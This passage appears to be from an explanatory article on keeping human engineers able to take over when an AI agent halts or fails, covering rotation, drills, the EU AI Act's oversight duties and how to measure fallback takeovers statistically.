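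Rotation gives an employer more potential fallback operators but gives each one less practice. If a company sets aside 60 repairs a month for people to do by hand, six engineers would get ten each, while 20 would get three each. Long-haul airlines have a similar problem because each flight has several pilots but only one landing. An employer facing many simultaneous halts might accept weaker skills in exchange for a larger pool, as long as everyone in it remains skilled enough to do the repair.

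Unannounced failures test readiness better than expected ones, but they need limits. Nobody should switch off an airliner's automation without warning during a passenger flight to test the crew. With a software agent, the employer can stage the failure on a copy of the system, or choose jobs that can safely wait while people work out what to do.

Hospitals rehearse working on paper in case their electronic records fail, and software companies such as Netflix shut down parts of their live systems to see whether the rest keeps working. These drills are good at exposing practical gaps, such as an expired password or a phone list stored only on the failed system. Annual drills are less suited to maintaining skill, so they work better as a check on regular practice than as a replacement for it. If people lost 10% of their remaining skill each month, they would have about 28% left by the next annual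 drill, compared with 73% if they practised every three months.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act covers competence in general terms. Under Article 14, makers of high-risk AI systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. This includes helping overseers stay aware of automation bias and letting them bring the system to a safe stop. Under Article 26, organisations that use such systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

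Under the Act as adopted in 2024, most of these duties were due to start in August 2026. The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them, so organisations should check which date now applies to their systems.

Gan and Gan point out that the Act does not specify how overseers should stay competent when AI does the routine work, or how anyone should check that they could manage when an automated component is unavailable. An employer might send staff on a course when the system is installed and never ask them to work without it. The American reactor rules are much more specific.

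The same number of hours would not suit every system the Act covers, since overseeing a recruitment tool has little in common with overseeing a power grid. Regulators could instead require each organisation to state what its overseers must be able to do unaided, how quickly, and how it knows they can. This requirement would still not cover many AI agents. For example, an agent that moves customer accounts between databases would probably not count as high-risk, so its owner would have to set the standard voluntarily.

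### How to test a fallback

An organisation can test its fallback by removing the AI and seeing what happens. It first has to define the task precisely, because "take over from the agent" would be too vague to test. For the halted database move, engineers might have to restore customers' access, leave no outdated copies behind and cancel the scheduled deletion, all within 30 minutes.

The organisation then removes the AI during an ordinary shift, without telling the engineers when. It should also switch off any chat assistant from the same provider, because a real outage would disable that too. On a live system, a second team can stand by to intervene before harm occurs, and each intervention counts as a failed takeover.

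Some AI failures are silent, so in some tests the AI should keep running but produce faulty work, leaving the engineers to notice the problem and decide to stop the AI. Gan and Gan recommend planting known errors in work that others have already verified, and counting false alarms as well as misses. They also recommend testing people on the kinds of cases that an interruption would bring. If the checker fails because the work has changed, tests on familiar cases will make staff look better prepared than they are.

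The three main measurements are time, errors and the number of cases handled. Suppose 12 engineers each take over a different halted job. Nine finish within 30 minutes, but two of those nine leave outdated copies in the new database. Only seven takeovers have succeeded, or 58%, even though an average completion time of 24 minutes would look reassuring. If two jobs halted at once and each engineer's chance of success were independent, both would be rescued only about a third of the time:

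0.58² ≈ 34%

The organisation should occasionally halt many jobs together and count how many are safe when the time runs out, because testing one engineer at a time can't show how many cases a shift can handle. If 40 jobs stop and four engineers are free, the test will also show who decides which jobs come first, and whether that person has enough information to choose.

Small tests leave a lot of uncertainty. With seven successes in 12 attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 28% to 85%. To be 95% confident that at least nine takeovers in ten would succeed, an organisation would need 29 successes in a row. Gan and Gan describe a similar problem with tests of error detection. If staff can catch half of all errors at a fixed rate of false alarms, a test with 100 faulty and 100 sound cases could give an estimate anywhere from about 31% to 69%. Most organisations will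 therefore have to combine results from several months or teams, and should be wary of reading much into small changes between tests.

The right remedy for a poor result depends on its cause. If engineers make the right repair but finish ten minutes late, extending the safe state may solve the problem more cheaply than training. If each engineer can rescue one job but 40 stop at once, the organisation needs more people, fewer agents or jobs that can wait. If engineers have enough time but choose the wrong repair, training is the better remedy. After making the change, the organisation should test the engineers on a job they have not seen before and count only the first attempt.
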